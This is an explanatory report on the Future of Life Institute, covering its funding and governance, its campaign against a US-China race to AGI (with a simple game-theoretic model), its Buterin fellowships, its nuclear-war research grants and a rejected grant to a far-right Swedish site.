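| Viktoriya Krakovna | $0 | $0 | $0 |

FLI paid Tegmark in 2022. The summary of the returns does not list the related organisations that paid him in 2023 and 2024. Lightcone's 2022 return lists its three officers' FLI salaries as pay from related organisations. Lightcone itself paid nobody, so adding its return to FLI's counts those salaries twice.

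In 2025 FLI paid one director, most likely its executive director, Aguirre, $470,826 in wages. It paid another director, whom it does not name, $333,185 in consulting fees for "various services". Whether these sums are reasonable depends on the work and on what similar charities pay, and the accounts do not compare them with pay at similar charities.

FLI refuses donations from large technology companies, companies trying to build AGI, and any government. This protects it from pressure by the companies it wants to see regulated, and FLI gives up little income by doing so as long as Lightcone provides 99% of its income. The rule does not stop FLI from accepting gifts from people who own shares in AI companies, and it does not govern how Lightcone invests. Lightcone's 2022 tax return does not identify the companies whose shares it held.

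On the same page, FLI states that Buterin "has no formal or informal role in our decision-making". None of the tax returns lists him as a director or officer, which supports the claim that he has no formal role. Financial records can't show whether he has an informal one.

The directors have no large outside donor to satisfy, which raises the question of who checks them. In law, self-dealing means a transaction between a private foundation and the people who control it. Public charities, including supporting organisations, come under a different rule that penalises insiders who receive more from the charity than their work or property is worth. Moving money to a sister charity does not break that rule, because the money stays in charitable hands. But the directors of the two charities decide how much to give each other's organisations, which of those organisations pay them, and what outsiders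 learn about it.

ProPublica labels FLI's tax return for 2022, and none of its others, "Reported conflict of interest transactions". The label probably reflects a question on Form 990 about business with insiders or their relatives, and paying two related directors could be enough to trigger it. It records a disclosure by FLI, not a finding of wrongdoing. No regulator or named critic appears to have accused the directors of enriching themselves.

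FLI points to its published conflict-of-interest policy, which covers all five directors. Lightcone reported that its board monitored compliance with its own policy throughout 2022 and found no conflicts. It also said that FLI had set the officers' pay according to FLI's policies. Independent accountants audit FLI every year and gave a clean opinion on its 2025 accounts.

An audit tests whether the accounts are accurate, but would not normally judge whether a grant was wise or a salary too high. A conflict-of-interest policy usually requires a director with a personal stake to step aside from the decision, which works well if Tallinn has an interest in one particular grant. But if sitting on both boards had counted as a conflict when FLI decided to fund Lightcone, only Krakovna could have voted. FLI could fairly reply that an unpaid seat on a sister charity's board is not a personal interest,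 and many charities take the same view. But that means no one independent of the founders had to approve the transfer of $162.6 million. FLI could address much of the concern by naming the recipients of the other $180.9 million and adding outside directors to Lightcone's board.

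## What does the Institute say about a race to AGI and about China?

The directors who control FLI's money have also argued publicly that companies and governments should stop or avoid a race to build AGI, because the winner probably could not control what it had built. FLI reached this position in steps. Its 2023 letter was about rival laboratories. From 2024 its leaders also wrote about rivalry between the United States and China, and in 2025 FLI called for a ban on superintelligence.

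### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in late March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. OpenAI had recently written that developers might "at some point" need independent review before training new systems, and the signatories replied, "That point is now."

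The letter describes a commercial race and does not mention China. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, quotes the passage about laboratories "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators cannot understand.

Soon after publishing the letter, FLI wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would not stop AI research in general or the use of products already on the market, and that it would apply only to a very small pool of developers. The FAQ describes the limit as models "larger" than GPT-4, but the letter's wording is "more powerful". Either limit would have been hard to apply, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size and there was no agreed measure of a model's power.

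Bengio, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari were among the first to sign, and more than 30,000 people eventually did. No leading laboratory paused. At the end of May, the Institute wrote in *FLI on A Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023) that there had been "no hint of a pause" and that competition had intensified. Musk announced his AI company, xAI, that July.

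### Tegmark on the "entente"

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) argued against a strategy for the race between states that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, call the "entente". Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build up its AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its rivals. This would give it a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only for a while, which it could use to set terms for everyone else.

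Tegmark argued that racing China to AGI would harm US national security, whatever one thinks of China. If the two countries race, he wrote, "the only winners will be machines". He distinguished an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", which both sides lose if either one finishes. His argument depends on the factual claim that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

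As an alternative, he proposed what he calls tool AI, meaning systems that people can control and use for particular purposes. To protect themselves, the United States and China would each set safety standards for their own companies, as they do for medicines or aircraft. Once both had standards, they would share an interest in stopping anyone else from building AGI.

Amodei could accept much of this and still want the lead, because a country can slow down to work on safety without falling behind only if it is well ahead of its rival. Tegmark evidently doubts that a leader would use its time that way. In a later post on the forum LessWrong, he described a camp within AI safety that aims to "race to superintelligence safely". He wrote that its members think superintelligence is inevitable and so would prefer their own group to build it first.

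### Aguirre's plan for limits

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) turned this stance into a policy proposal. He wants governments to close the "gates" to AI that is at once smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose. Systems with only one or two of these properties could go ahead, such as a program that predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any biologist but is neither general nor autonomous.

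In the executive summary of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre names AI itself as the "inevitable winner" of a long race, because it would be a faster and cheaper alternative to people in the economy and in decision-making. Without any conflict between people and machines, companies and ministries could hand over one job after another until people no longer ran much of importance. Aguirre compares the limits he wants with those that governments already place on nuclear technology and on the genetic engineering of humans.

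In a shorter version of the essay, Aguirre (2025) lists hard limits on computing power, stronger liability and comprehensive safety standards. The limits on computing power are the most specific. Aguirre proposes a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) for training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running one. The training ceiling is roughly fifty times what outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, so it would have allowed a lot of training that the pause letter would have stopped. Under the liability proposal, the maker of a system with all three properties would have to pay for the harm it did even if nobody could show that the maker had been careless.

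Aguirre later wrote another essay, *Control Inversion*, for readers who want AGI as a tool of national power. According to its subtitle on the Keep the Future Human site, superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it".

### The ban on superintelligence and the statements of 2026

On 22 October 2025 FLI published the Statement on Superintelligence. More than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities had signed it, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the total later passed 50,000. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reproduces the text.

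This ban would cover less than Aguirre's, since AGI at roughly human level falls outside it, but it has no six-month limit. Its single sentence leaves out who would enforce the ban and what would happen if one country refused, which made it easy for people who agree on little else to sign. The Future of Life Institute pointed with some pride to two signatories, Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former adviser, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Their signatures are good evidence that both dislike the idea of superintelligence, but little evidence of what either would concede to China.

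FLI's proposal for a global agreement has to be pieced together from these texts. Each government would first set binding limits on its own companies' computing power, which is easier to measure than intelligence. The United States and China would then bring in other countries. The ban on superintelligence would end only when scientists and the public were satisfied. In 2026 FLI also opened a Global Governance hub, which it announced in its monthly newsletter.

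The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published a much fuller plan, with aims close to FLI's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of training, track AI chips to enforce the cap and ban research that leads towards superintelligence.

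FLI's own latest demands are for national laws. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, responded on 24 September to a week of speeches about AI at the United Nations. He wants every country to do four things at once:

- license AI companies, which would have to guarantee that a system is safe and controllable before they develop it and again before they release it
- make the companies liable for harm, and their executives criminally liable if the harm is significant
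- halt the most dangerous lines of work, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems
- shut companies out of the national market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements

The last measure gives a country some influence over foreign developers without a treaty. For example, a Chinese company that wanted European customers would have to meet European rules. The measure would not affect a company that sells only at home, or a government's secret project.

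In the statement, Aguirre blames "Silicon Valley's race-to-replace" and does not mention China. The next day the United States and China announced that they would hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). FLI's next statement on AI policy came on 28 September, when its director of policy, Mark Brakel, responded to a separate document, a joint call by heads of state for control of frontier AI. His headline demand was that AI companies limit recursive self-improvement.

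### The argument as a game

FLI's central argument is that the first to build a system nobody can control wins nothing. Whether that is a reason to hold back depends on how likely the builder is to lose control. A simple game, with invented numbers, makes this dependence exact.

Two countries each choose to race or to hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. If one builds AGI and keeps control of it, that country gains *W* = 20 and the other, now at its mercy, loses *L* = 40. If the builder loses control, each country loses *C* = 100. Let *p* be the probability that a country racing alone keeps control.

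Suppose the other side holds back. Racing then scores *pW* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average, and holding back scores 0. Racing pays only if

*p* > *C* / (*W* + *C*)

which here is 100/120, or about 83%. The threshold depends on how bad losing control is compared with how good winning is.

| Loss if control fails, compared with gain from winning | Racing pays if the chance of control is above |
|---|---|
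| A quarter as large | 20% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Five times as large | 83% |
| A hundred times as large | 99% |

If people can get many of AGI's benefits from safer tool AI, winning the race is worth less. Halving *W* to 10 raises the threshold from 83% to 91%.

Suppose the other side races. A country that holds back no longer gets 0. Its rival may dominate it or lose control, so its average score is −*pL* − (1 − *p*)*C*. If it races too, assume it has an even chance of finishing first and the winner keeps control with probability *q*. Its average score is then *q*(*W* − *L*)/2 − (1 − *q*)*C*. With *p* and *q* both at 50%, the scores are as follows, with country A's first in each cell.

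| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −70, −40 |
| **A races** | −40, −70 | −55, −55 |

A does best by matching B's choice, so the stable outcomes are for both countries to hold back or for both to race. This makes it an assurance game, in which each country would hold back if it were confident that the other would. With these numbers, A should race only if it thinks B is more than 73% likely to be racing.

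When a rival is racing, the chance of control itself matters much less than how much competition reduces it. Racing back is the better choice if *q*/*p* is greater than (*C* − *L*) / (*C* + (*W* − *L*)/2), which is two-thirds here. If haste cut the chance of control from 50% to 30%, a country would do slightly better to hold back even while its rival raced, with a payoff of −70 compared with −73 for racing. If haste did not reduce the chance of control, racing back would be better whenever that chance was above zero.

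Tegmark's suicide race is the case where *p* and *q* are close to zero. Racing alone then scores about −100, so neither country would choose it. But holding back while the rival races also scores about −100. By this argument, each country has a strong reason to want both to stop, though it has almost no basis for deciding what to do if it cannot get the other to stop.

If *p* and *q* are 90% instead, racing against a country that holds back scores +8, and racing against one that also races scores −19, up from −46. Each side races whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had raced, which is the prisoner's dilemma. This is awkward for FLI, because progress on controlling AI would make AGI safer to build but would make an agreement not to build it harder to keep.

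*Against Racing to AGI* quotes and disputes a passage in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says that in a race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". In the game, a greater fear of China corresponds to a larger *L*. Raising *L* from 40 to 90 makes racing against a racer far more attractive, because racing then remains the better choice until haste has destroyed most of the chance of control. But it does not change the 83% threshold, so the prospect of Chinese domination, however terrible, is no reason to race against a China that has stopped.

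### Would China hold back?

Each government acts on its own estimate of *p*, the chance of control. If American officials think it is 50% and Chinese officials think it is 90%, China races and the best American response is to race too. Much of the dispute over FLI's stance is therefore about how likely Chinese officials think control is.

Chinese leaders do talk about losing control of AI. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that President Xi Jinping warned of a "loss of control" of the technology in June 2026, and in July called on countries to ensure that AI stays under human control. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan,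 an American analyst of Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

In 2026 Tegmark also joined Senator Bernie Sanders at a public event with two Chinese experts, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Pekingnology, a newsletter on China, published the transcript, in which Zeng agrees that uncontrolled AI development threatens humanity. American conservatives were scornful, and the Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade* quotes a critic who thinks Beijing encourages such views to slow America down. The event shows that some prominent Chinese experts share FLI's fear, but neither Xue nor Zeng speaks for the government, so it is weak evidence of what agreements Beijing would sign.

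Evidence that Beijing would slow down is much weaker. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that the Chinese government has rejected calls to slow development and sees them as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance". The Institute for Peace and Diplomacy (2026) agrees with Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations that Beijing mainly fears falling further behind the United States. The *Qiushi* article does not call for slowing down, and jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", the kind of work Aguirre wants to halt. He suspects that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, they may expect to stay in control of what they build.

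In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), the economist Noah Smith concludes from this that Americans who worry about AI also need to make China "properly scared". In the game, that means lowering China's estimate of *p* until holding back is its own best choice. Chinese officials would have to trust the evidence, which is difficult when it comes from their main rival. According to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV has already warned that safety talks could be another attempt to contain China.

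Experts on U.S.-China diplomacy mostly recommend more modest goals. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, think neither country is ready to slow down but that the two have plenty to discuss. Three American specialists who visited Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to talk about loss of control write in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* that they came back convinced structured talks were possible. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want only a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiation. After Trump and Xi met in November, Trump said they would agree on "joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control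 of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this.

None of this amounts to a limit on building AGI. Tegmark's claim that China has its own reasons to stop is plausible, and Chinese leaders have given it more support in 2026 than they had when he wrote. Their policy so far suggests they don't find those reasons strong enough, though this is still unknown.

### Could anyone check?

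Even if two governments want to stop, each might suspect the other of continuing in secret. The physicists Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the security company Gladstone AI, interviewed arms control negotiators and concluded that a treaty was unlikely. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris called a treaty a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects a deadly AI accident to push Trump and Xi into an emergency deal instead, but warns that the technology to verify such a deal with confidence does not exist today.

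Scher and colleagues give the best technical answer. Training a very large model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which a few companies make. Inspectors who know where the chips are and can check how they are used could notice a forbidden training run. The MIRI team thinks this would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but concedes that better AI, or new ways of developing it, could weaken the agreement. For example, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would not stop someone who could build a dangerous system with a tenth as much.

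How good the checking has to be depends on the same probability of control. At 50%, the example country could tolerate up to a 73% chance that its rival was cheating. With *p* and *q* at 80%, it should race once that chance passes 14%. An agreement can therefore survive poor inspection if both governments fear losing control, but not if both are confident of keeping it.

### Would a pause give away the lead?

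American politicians usually object in simpler terms. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that if the United States rushes regulations into law, it "will lose the race to China". Senator Ted Cruz said that if there are going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American. Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" All three assume that the winner stays in charge, an assumption Tegmark and Aguirre reject.

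Amodei takes a more careful position. In September he called for the leading laboratories to slow down together, but he also wants democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible, to provide "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively". China's Foreign Ministry responded that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the governance of AI, so trying to keep the lead that would let Washington slow down may also lead Beijing to speed up.

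Scott Alexander doubts that a small lead in AI matters much. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he compares AI with the stealth bomber. When the United States built one, its rivals had slightly worse planes, whereas a country without nuclear weapons had nothing comparable. AI would resemble nuclear weapons only if it improved so fast that a six-month lead became overwhelming overnight. If Alexander is right about gradual progress, a pause would set the United States back less than Johnson fears, but Tegmark's image of a finish line that destroys both runners would also fit less well.

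Some writers on the left think the race is largely a pretext. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* argues that executives and officials use the Chinese threat to justify building data centres that most Americans do not want. That may explain some of the rhetoric, but the argument can be true even if it suits them, and Zhipu's plans are real enough.

FLI can credibly answer the charge that it wants America to disarm alone, at least for its earlier texts. The pause letter was addressed to all the key actors, and Tegmark's plan depends on the United States and China both having safety standards. The September 2026 statement is harder to defend. Aguirre wants every country to act "immediately", and does not make one country's halt depend on another's. If the United States complied and China did not, the result would be the −70 in the table. Aguirre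 could reply that the difference between −70 and −55 matters little for an uncontrollable system, and that somebody has to go first, though only the second reply would probably impress Cruz.

### Harms that AI is already causing

Other critics object to the whole subject. The pause letter cited a paper on language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, who replied that the letter dwelt on imagined dangers and neglected real ones, such as exploited workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, makes a related case in *The AGI Mythology*. The paper calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments" and argues that the promise of imminent AGI makes the industry's course look inevitable and essential to American dominance, which tilts many other debates about AI in the industry's favour.

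FLI agrees with AI Now that nothing about the present course is inevitable, but they disagree on whether AGI is close. By warning that it is, FLI may help AI companies convince investors and governments that they are about to build something enormously powerful. That is a drawback of FLI's stance, though it would not be a reason to stay silent if the warning were correct.

FLI has moved some way towards these critics since 2023. Aguirre's demands for licensing and liability would apply both to a company whose chatbot harms a child and to one that builds an AGI, and he appeals to the concerns of parents and families as well as to fears of extinction. In 2026 FLI also told its subscribers about a new hub on AI litigation and a settlement by Meta in a child safety case. But its case against racing still depends on the risk of a future loss of control, so it gives little reason to oppose a race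 to someone who thinks that risk is remote.

### Chips and export controls

FLI does not oppose every policy meant to keep the United States ahead. Washington restricts China's access to the most advanced AI chips, though it allows some sales under licence, including Nvidia's H200. In March 2025, FLI recommended a related measure, export controls on advanced AI models, for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

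Aguirre's limits on computing power also need many of the same tools as export controls, including a way to know who owns the chips and where they are. A chip that can prove its location helps American officials catch smugglers and would help international inspectors find hidden data centres. FLI worked on this kind of hardware with the French company Mithril Security in 2023 and has funded research on enforcing international limits.

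Aguirre's ceilings have a different purpose from export controls, which restrict China but leave American companies free to build whatever they like. The ceilings would restrict both countries. An official who wants to win the race and a campaigner who wants to end it could therefore support the same rule on chip security but disagree about what should follow, especially whether to limit American companies too.

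FLI could in principle propose that the United States ease its chip export controls in return for Chinese limits on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wants Washington to reject any such trade, as it did in 2024. The first official talks, held in Geneva that year, went badly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent diplomats who mainly wanted the controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls off the agenda. Aguirre's statement of September 2026 does not mention chips. Keeping the controls while proposing a joint halt would fit FLI's texts, but it would also confirm the suspicion in Beijing that talk of AI safety is a new way to contain China.

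## Whom did it fund first, and how were grantees chosen?

Outside applicants could compete for only a small part of Buterin's money. On 2 July 2021, Gilgallon (2021) announced a multi-year, $25 million grants programme in the *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*. That was less than 5% of what FLI held at the end of the year. VICE World News later mistook the $25 million for Buterin's whole gift.

The programme focused on existential risk, meaning events that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically limit its potential. The Future of Life Institute gave it four aims. The first was to reduce such risks directly, for example by making sure that increasingly powerful AI serves humanity's interests. The others were to prevent things that destroy cooperation between countries, such as nuclear war or an arms race in autonomous weapons; to support institutions that improve cooperation; and to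 develop shared visions of a good future that would give countries a reason to work together.

FLI justified this emphasis by arguing that "technology is not a zero-sum game" and that humanity would most likely flourish or fail together. Tegmark made much the same argument about AGI three years later, but FLI did not mention an AGI race in 2021.

FLI planned to award "Shiba Inu Grants" for projects and Buterin Fellowships to people early in their careers. Before the pause letter, it opened two research competitions, one for grants on the consequences of nuclear war and one for fellowships in AI safety.

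### The Buterin fellowships

The fellowships pay for a PhD or a postdoctoral position in what FLI calls AI existential safety. *Announcing the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI Existential Safety* (2021), written by someone who helped run them, sets out the original terms.

| | PhD | Postdoctoral |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 years, with a possible extension | 3 years, renewed each year if progress is satisfactory |
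| Yearly stipend in the US, UK and Canada | up to $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Tuition and fees | paid | not applicable |
| Research expenses | $10,000 | up to $10,000 |
| First deadline | 29 October 2021 | 5 November 2021 |

FLI adjusted the stipend to local conditions in other countries. The funding was tied to the student rather than a university, and applicants did not need to have a university place yet. FLI reimbursed shortlisted applicants' fees for applying to up to five PhD programmes and invited them to a session on which research groups would suit them. People already doing a PhD could apply only if they had no other funding for this kind of work.

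Almost 100 people applied in the first round. A panel of 25 academics from outside FLI chose eight PhD students and one postdoctoral researcher, according to the *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022). Stephen Casper at MIT worked on making AI systems robust and easier to interpret, and Xin Cynthia Chen at ETH Zurich worked on safer reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Usman Anwar was at Cambridge and Zhijing Jin at the Max Planck Institute. The other four PhD students, Erik Jenner, Erik Jones, Alexander Pan and Johannes Treutlein, were all at Berkeley, as was the postdoctoral fellow, Nisan Stiennon, who worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded. Five of the nine winners were at one university, but few universities had a group working on the subject in 2022.

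FLI's definition of eligible research has two parts. An applicant can study the most probable ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and which research would best reduce that risk. Or the applicant can do technical work that might, if it succeeded, bring the risk from very powerful AI down to "extremely low levels". The examples in the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* include these:

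- ways to check whether a system would behave dangerously in situations unlike those it was trained on
- ways to give systems goals that do not reward them for deceiving their overseers or amassing resources
- protection of advanced AI against cyberattacks

The fellowship does not cover work that only aims to stop self-driving cars from crashing or to prevent racial bias in software that predicts reoffending, though FLI considers such work valuable. It also excludes research that simply makes AI more capable.

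Either kind of work can still qualify if the applicant has a coherent plan to apply it to existential risk, so the boundary is loose in practice. Jin first worked on language technology for social good. Her group has since published on whether language models lean towards democratic or authoritarian politics, and on whether a society of AI agents can share a resource without exhausting it. The work of Casper, Chen and Anwar fit the definition more closely. They helped write a 2023 paper on the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings.

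| Class | PhD fellows | Postdoctoral fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | 1 |
| 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 |
| 2025 | 2 | none listed |

The first class was by far the largest. Six of the 15 PhD fellows have been at Berkeley, two each at Stanford and Cambridge, and one each at Oxford, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, ETH Zurich and the Max Planck Institute.

If all 19 fellows drew a full stipend for the full term, their stipends would cost about $4 million. Tuition would add a few million more, though FLI and Open Philanthropy split the cost equally for fellows who also won Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship in 2022. Kindora lists a payment of $161,865 from FLI to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, for an AI fellowship programme, which was probably part of FLI's half. Even with the $3 million or more that FLI offered for nuclear research, this comes to well under $25 million. FLI may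 have counted some of its later calls towards that $25 million.

Fellowship winners must now acknowledge FLI's view that it is "a net negative for humanity" to work, even on a safety team, for a company that is racing to build AGI and not pushing for strong, binding regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Winners must also agree that if they join such a company within two years of finishing the fellowship, they will give half of their gross pay, including stock options and bonuses, to a charity acceptable to both them and FLI.

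Neither the 2021 announcement nor Jones's newsletter includes this condition, so FLI most likely added it later. FLI says it wants to build a research community without financial conflicts of interest, but the condition will put off good applicants who think the people best placed to make AI safe are those with access to the most advanced systems, which are mostly inside these companies. The promise does not stop anyone from taking such a job, and FLI mentions no penalty for breaking it.

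FLI runs the fellowships with the Beneficial AI Foundation, a related organisation. The last deadlines were 21 November 2025 for PhD students and 5 January 2026 for postdoctoral researchers. FLI will take no applications in the autumn of 2026 while it reconsiders the programme, and its *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* gives no date for a decision.

### Research on the consequences of nuclear war

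In autumn 2022, citing recent threats to use nuclear weapons, FLI offered at least $3 million for research on the consequences of nuclear war, excluding research on how to prevent it. A typical grant was $100,000 to $500,000 for up to three years, according to Akhil (2022) in *FLI September 2022 Newsletter*.

Most of the winners worked on nuclear winter. Nuclear explosions over cities would start huge fires, and the heat could carry smoke into the stratosphere, where no rain would wash it out. The smoke would block sunlight for years, the planet would cool, and harvests would fail far from the fighting. Every step in this chain is uncertain, and the ten projects in the Future of Life Institute's *Nuclear War Research* cover nearly all of them:

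- **Targets.** One project was to list military targets in NATO countries, Russia and their allies. Another was to write open software for building war scenarios, with a simpler version for journalists and the public.
- **Fire and smoke.** One team would model how fire spreads through a city and how high the smoke rises. Another would add the organic particles that earlier studies had left out, though in forest fires there can be over ten times as much of them as soot.
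- **Climate and ozone.** One team would simulate three possible wars with a detailed climate model. Two others would study damage to the ozone layer, including by chlorine from burning plastics, and what the extra ultraviolet light would do to crops and plankton.
- **Food.** Three teams would estimate the loss of harvests, one of them by improving three crop models that handle frost and waterlogged soil badly.

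Alan Robock of Rutgers University received $500,000 for *Impacts of Nuclear War on Agriculture and Global Food Security* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), one of the food projects. His team had already estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Christian Folberth of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria received $462,024 for *Advanced ensemble projections for indirect impacts of nuclear war*. James Haywood of the University of Exeter received $272,000 for *SHIVER*, which covered the climate simulations. Owen Brian Toon of the University of Colorado led *Studies of Environmental Impacts of Nuclear Conflicts*, which covered targets.

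In August 2022, before their FLI grant, Robock and Toon were among eight scientists who received FLI's Future of Life Award, worth $50,000 a person, for discovering and publicising nuclear winter. Because FLI had just honoured them, its grant could look as if it had been decided in advance. They also already had a much larger grant. Open Philanthropy had recommended $3 million for their research in April 2020, according to its *Rutgers University — Nuclear Conflict Climate Modeling (2020)*.

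The other awards make that less worrying. Haywood planned to compare his results with those of earlier, less detailed models. Folberth criticised earlier studies for omitting many uncertainties about crops, and Robock's estimates had used only one climate model, one crop model and one fishery model. FLI therefore paid other scientists to check the results it had celebrated, and some of them might have found that the famine would be smaller.

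FLI had also invited proposals on nuclear testing, military doctrine and psychological harm, but none of the ten winning projects is mainly about these topics. FLI posted Robock's grant on 22 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, though the scientists had submitted their proposals by February.

### Hopeful futures

The programme's fourth aim, shared visions of a good future, received less money. FLI held a worldbuilding contest in which entrants described a plausible and hopeful future with advanced AI. FLI's *2022 Grants* also lists the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology and runs the Existential Hope project. According to Kindora, FLI reported in a later tax return that it gave Foresight $247,000 for a course and a set of tools for worldbuilding.

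These projects came from the idea that people cooperate more readily if they have something to aim for. FLI did not say how it would tell whether a story about the future had that effect, which would be very hard to measure.

### How an open call works

FLI's call for nuclear research had the most detailed rules of this period, and it went as follows:

1. Each applicant sent a letter of intent by 15 November 2022, with a summary of up to 500 words, a draft budget and a list of publications.
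2. A panel that FLI had assembled screened the letters, and FLI invited some applicants to go further.
3. Those applicants sent full proposals of up to 15 pages by 19 February 2023. They also declared their other funding and suggested three reviewers.
4. Outside experts reviewed the proposals in confidence, and a panel of scientists ranked them and adjusted budgets where necessary.
5. FLI recommended the winners to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, where it had a donor-advised fund. The foundation checked the universities and paid them, and FLI followed the work through progress reports.

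Reviewers had to rank proposals by expected scientific impact per dollar, which favours cheap projects. FLI also limited overhead, the share that a university keeps for its buildings and administration, to 15% of a project's direct costs. Universities with higher overhead had to pay the difference. Researchers without a university could sometimes receive money through another nonprofit.

FLI gave some of its nuclear war funding through CAF America, a charity that passes donations on to organisations in other countries. Kindora lists $619,861 given this way for university research.

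The outside reviewers are the main strength of this process, because a director who favoured an applicant would have to persuade them. But FLI chose the subject and picked the panel, and because the reviews are confidential, nobody outside can check whether a reviewer had ties to an applicant. These limits are normal in scientific funding, and government agencies work in much the same way.

### How FLI chose organisations directly

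In 2021 FLI announced that it would not accept unsolicited applications, "for efficiency and fairness", so an organisation could get money only by answering a call or if FLI approached it. The policy saves a small staff from reading hundreds of requests. FLI introduced its grants team that year as two people, Andrea Berman and Daniel Filan. But the policy also favours organisations that the directors already know, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of fairness.

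The Future of Life Institute's *2021 Grants* highlights three recipients: the Improve the News Foundation, the biodiversity project Wise Ancestors, and The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. In 2022 FLI added Foresight and the AI Policy Hub at Berkeley, which trains graduate students in AI policy. FLI's *2023 Grants* lists 16 organisations but doesn't give the months of their grants, so some may also have come before the letter.

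FLI published the steps behind these grants only in January 2023, when it had to explain a proposal it had rejected. According to its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023), FLI first evaluates and vets a proposal. If it intends to fund the proposal, it tells the applicant, and only then investigates the applicant further. If it finds no problem, it sends a contract and then pays.

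The seven steps did not include outside review, and the closest scrutiny came after FLI had told the applicant yes. FLI also said in the same statement that it had received "scores of grant applications" in 2022 and was open to proposals from media organisations, and it is unclear how this fits with refusing unsolicited applications.

### The Nya Dagbladet case

*Nya Dagbladet* ("New Daily") is a small far-right Swedish news website. In August 2022 FLI decided to give $100,000 to a foundation the site was setting up. Tegmark confirmed in a letter to Markus Andersson, the editor-in-chief, that FLI had "approved a grant" and intended to pay promptly once the foundation had registered as a nonprofit. The foundation registered that October, with the site's senior editors as its board.

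Expo, a Stockholm organisation that monitors the far right, found the letter through a public records request to the Swedish authorities handling the registration. It contacted FLI on 15 December, and FLI replied the same day that it would not fund the project. Expo called *Nya Dagbladet* "pro-Nazi" in an article published on 13 January 2023, and VICE World News covered the story a few days later.

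VICE reported that the site had published Holocaust revisionism and promoted ethnopluralism, a racist doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart. Before Sweden's September 2022 election, one of its editors urged readers to support the Nordic Resistance Movement, a violent neo-Nazi group, and praised it for opposing "Jewish interest groups".

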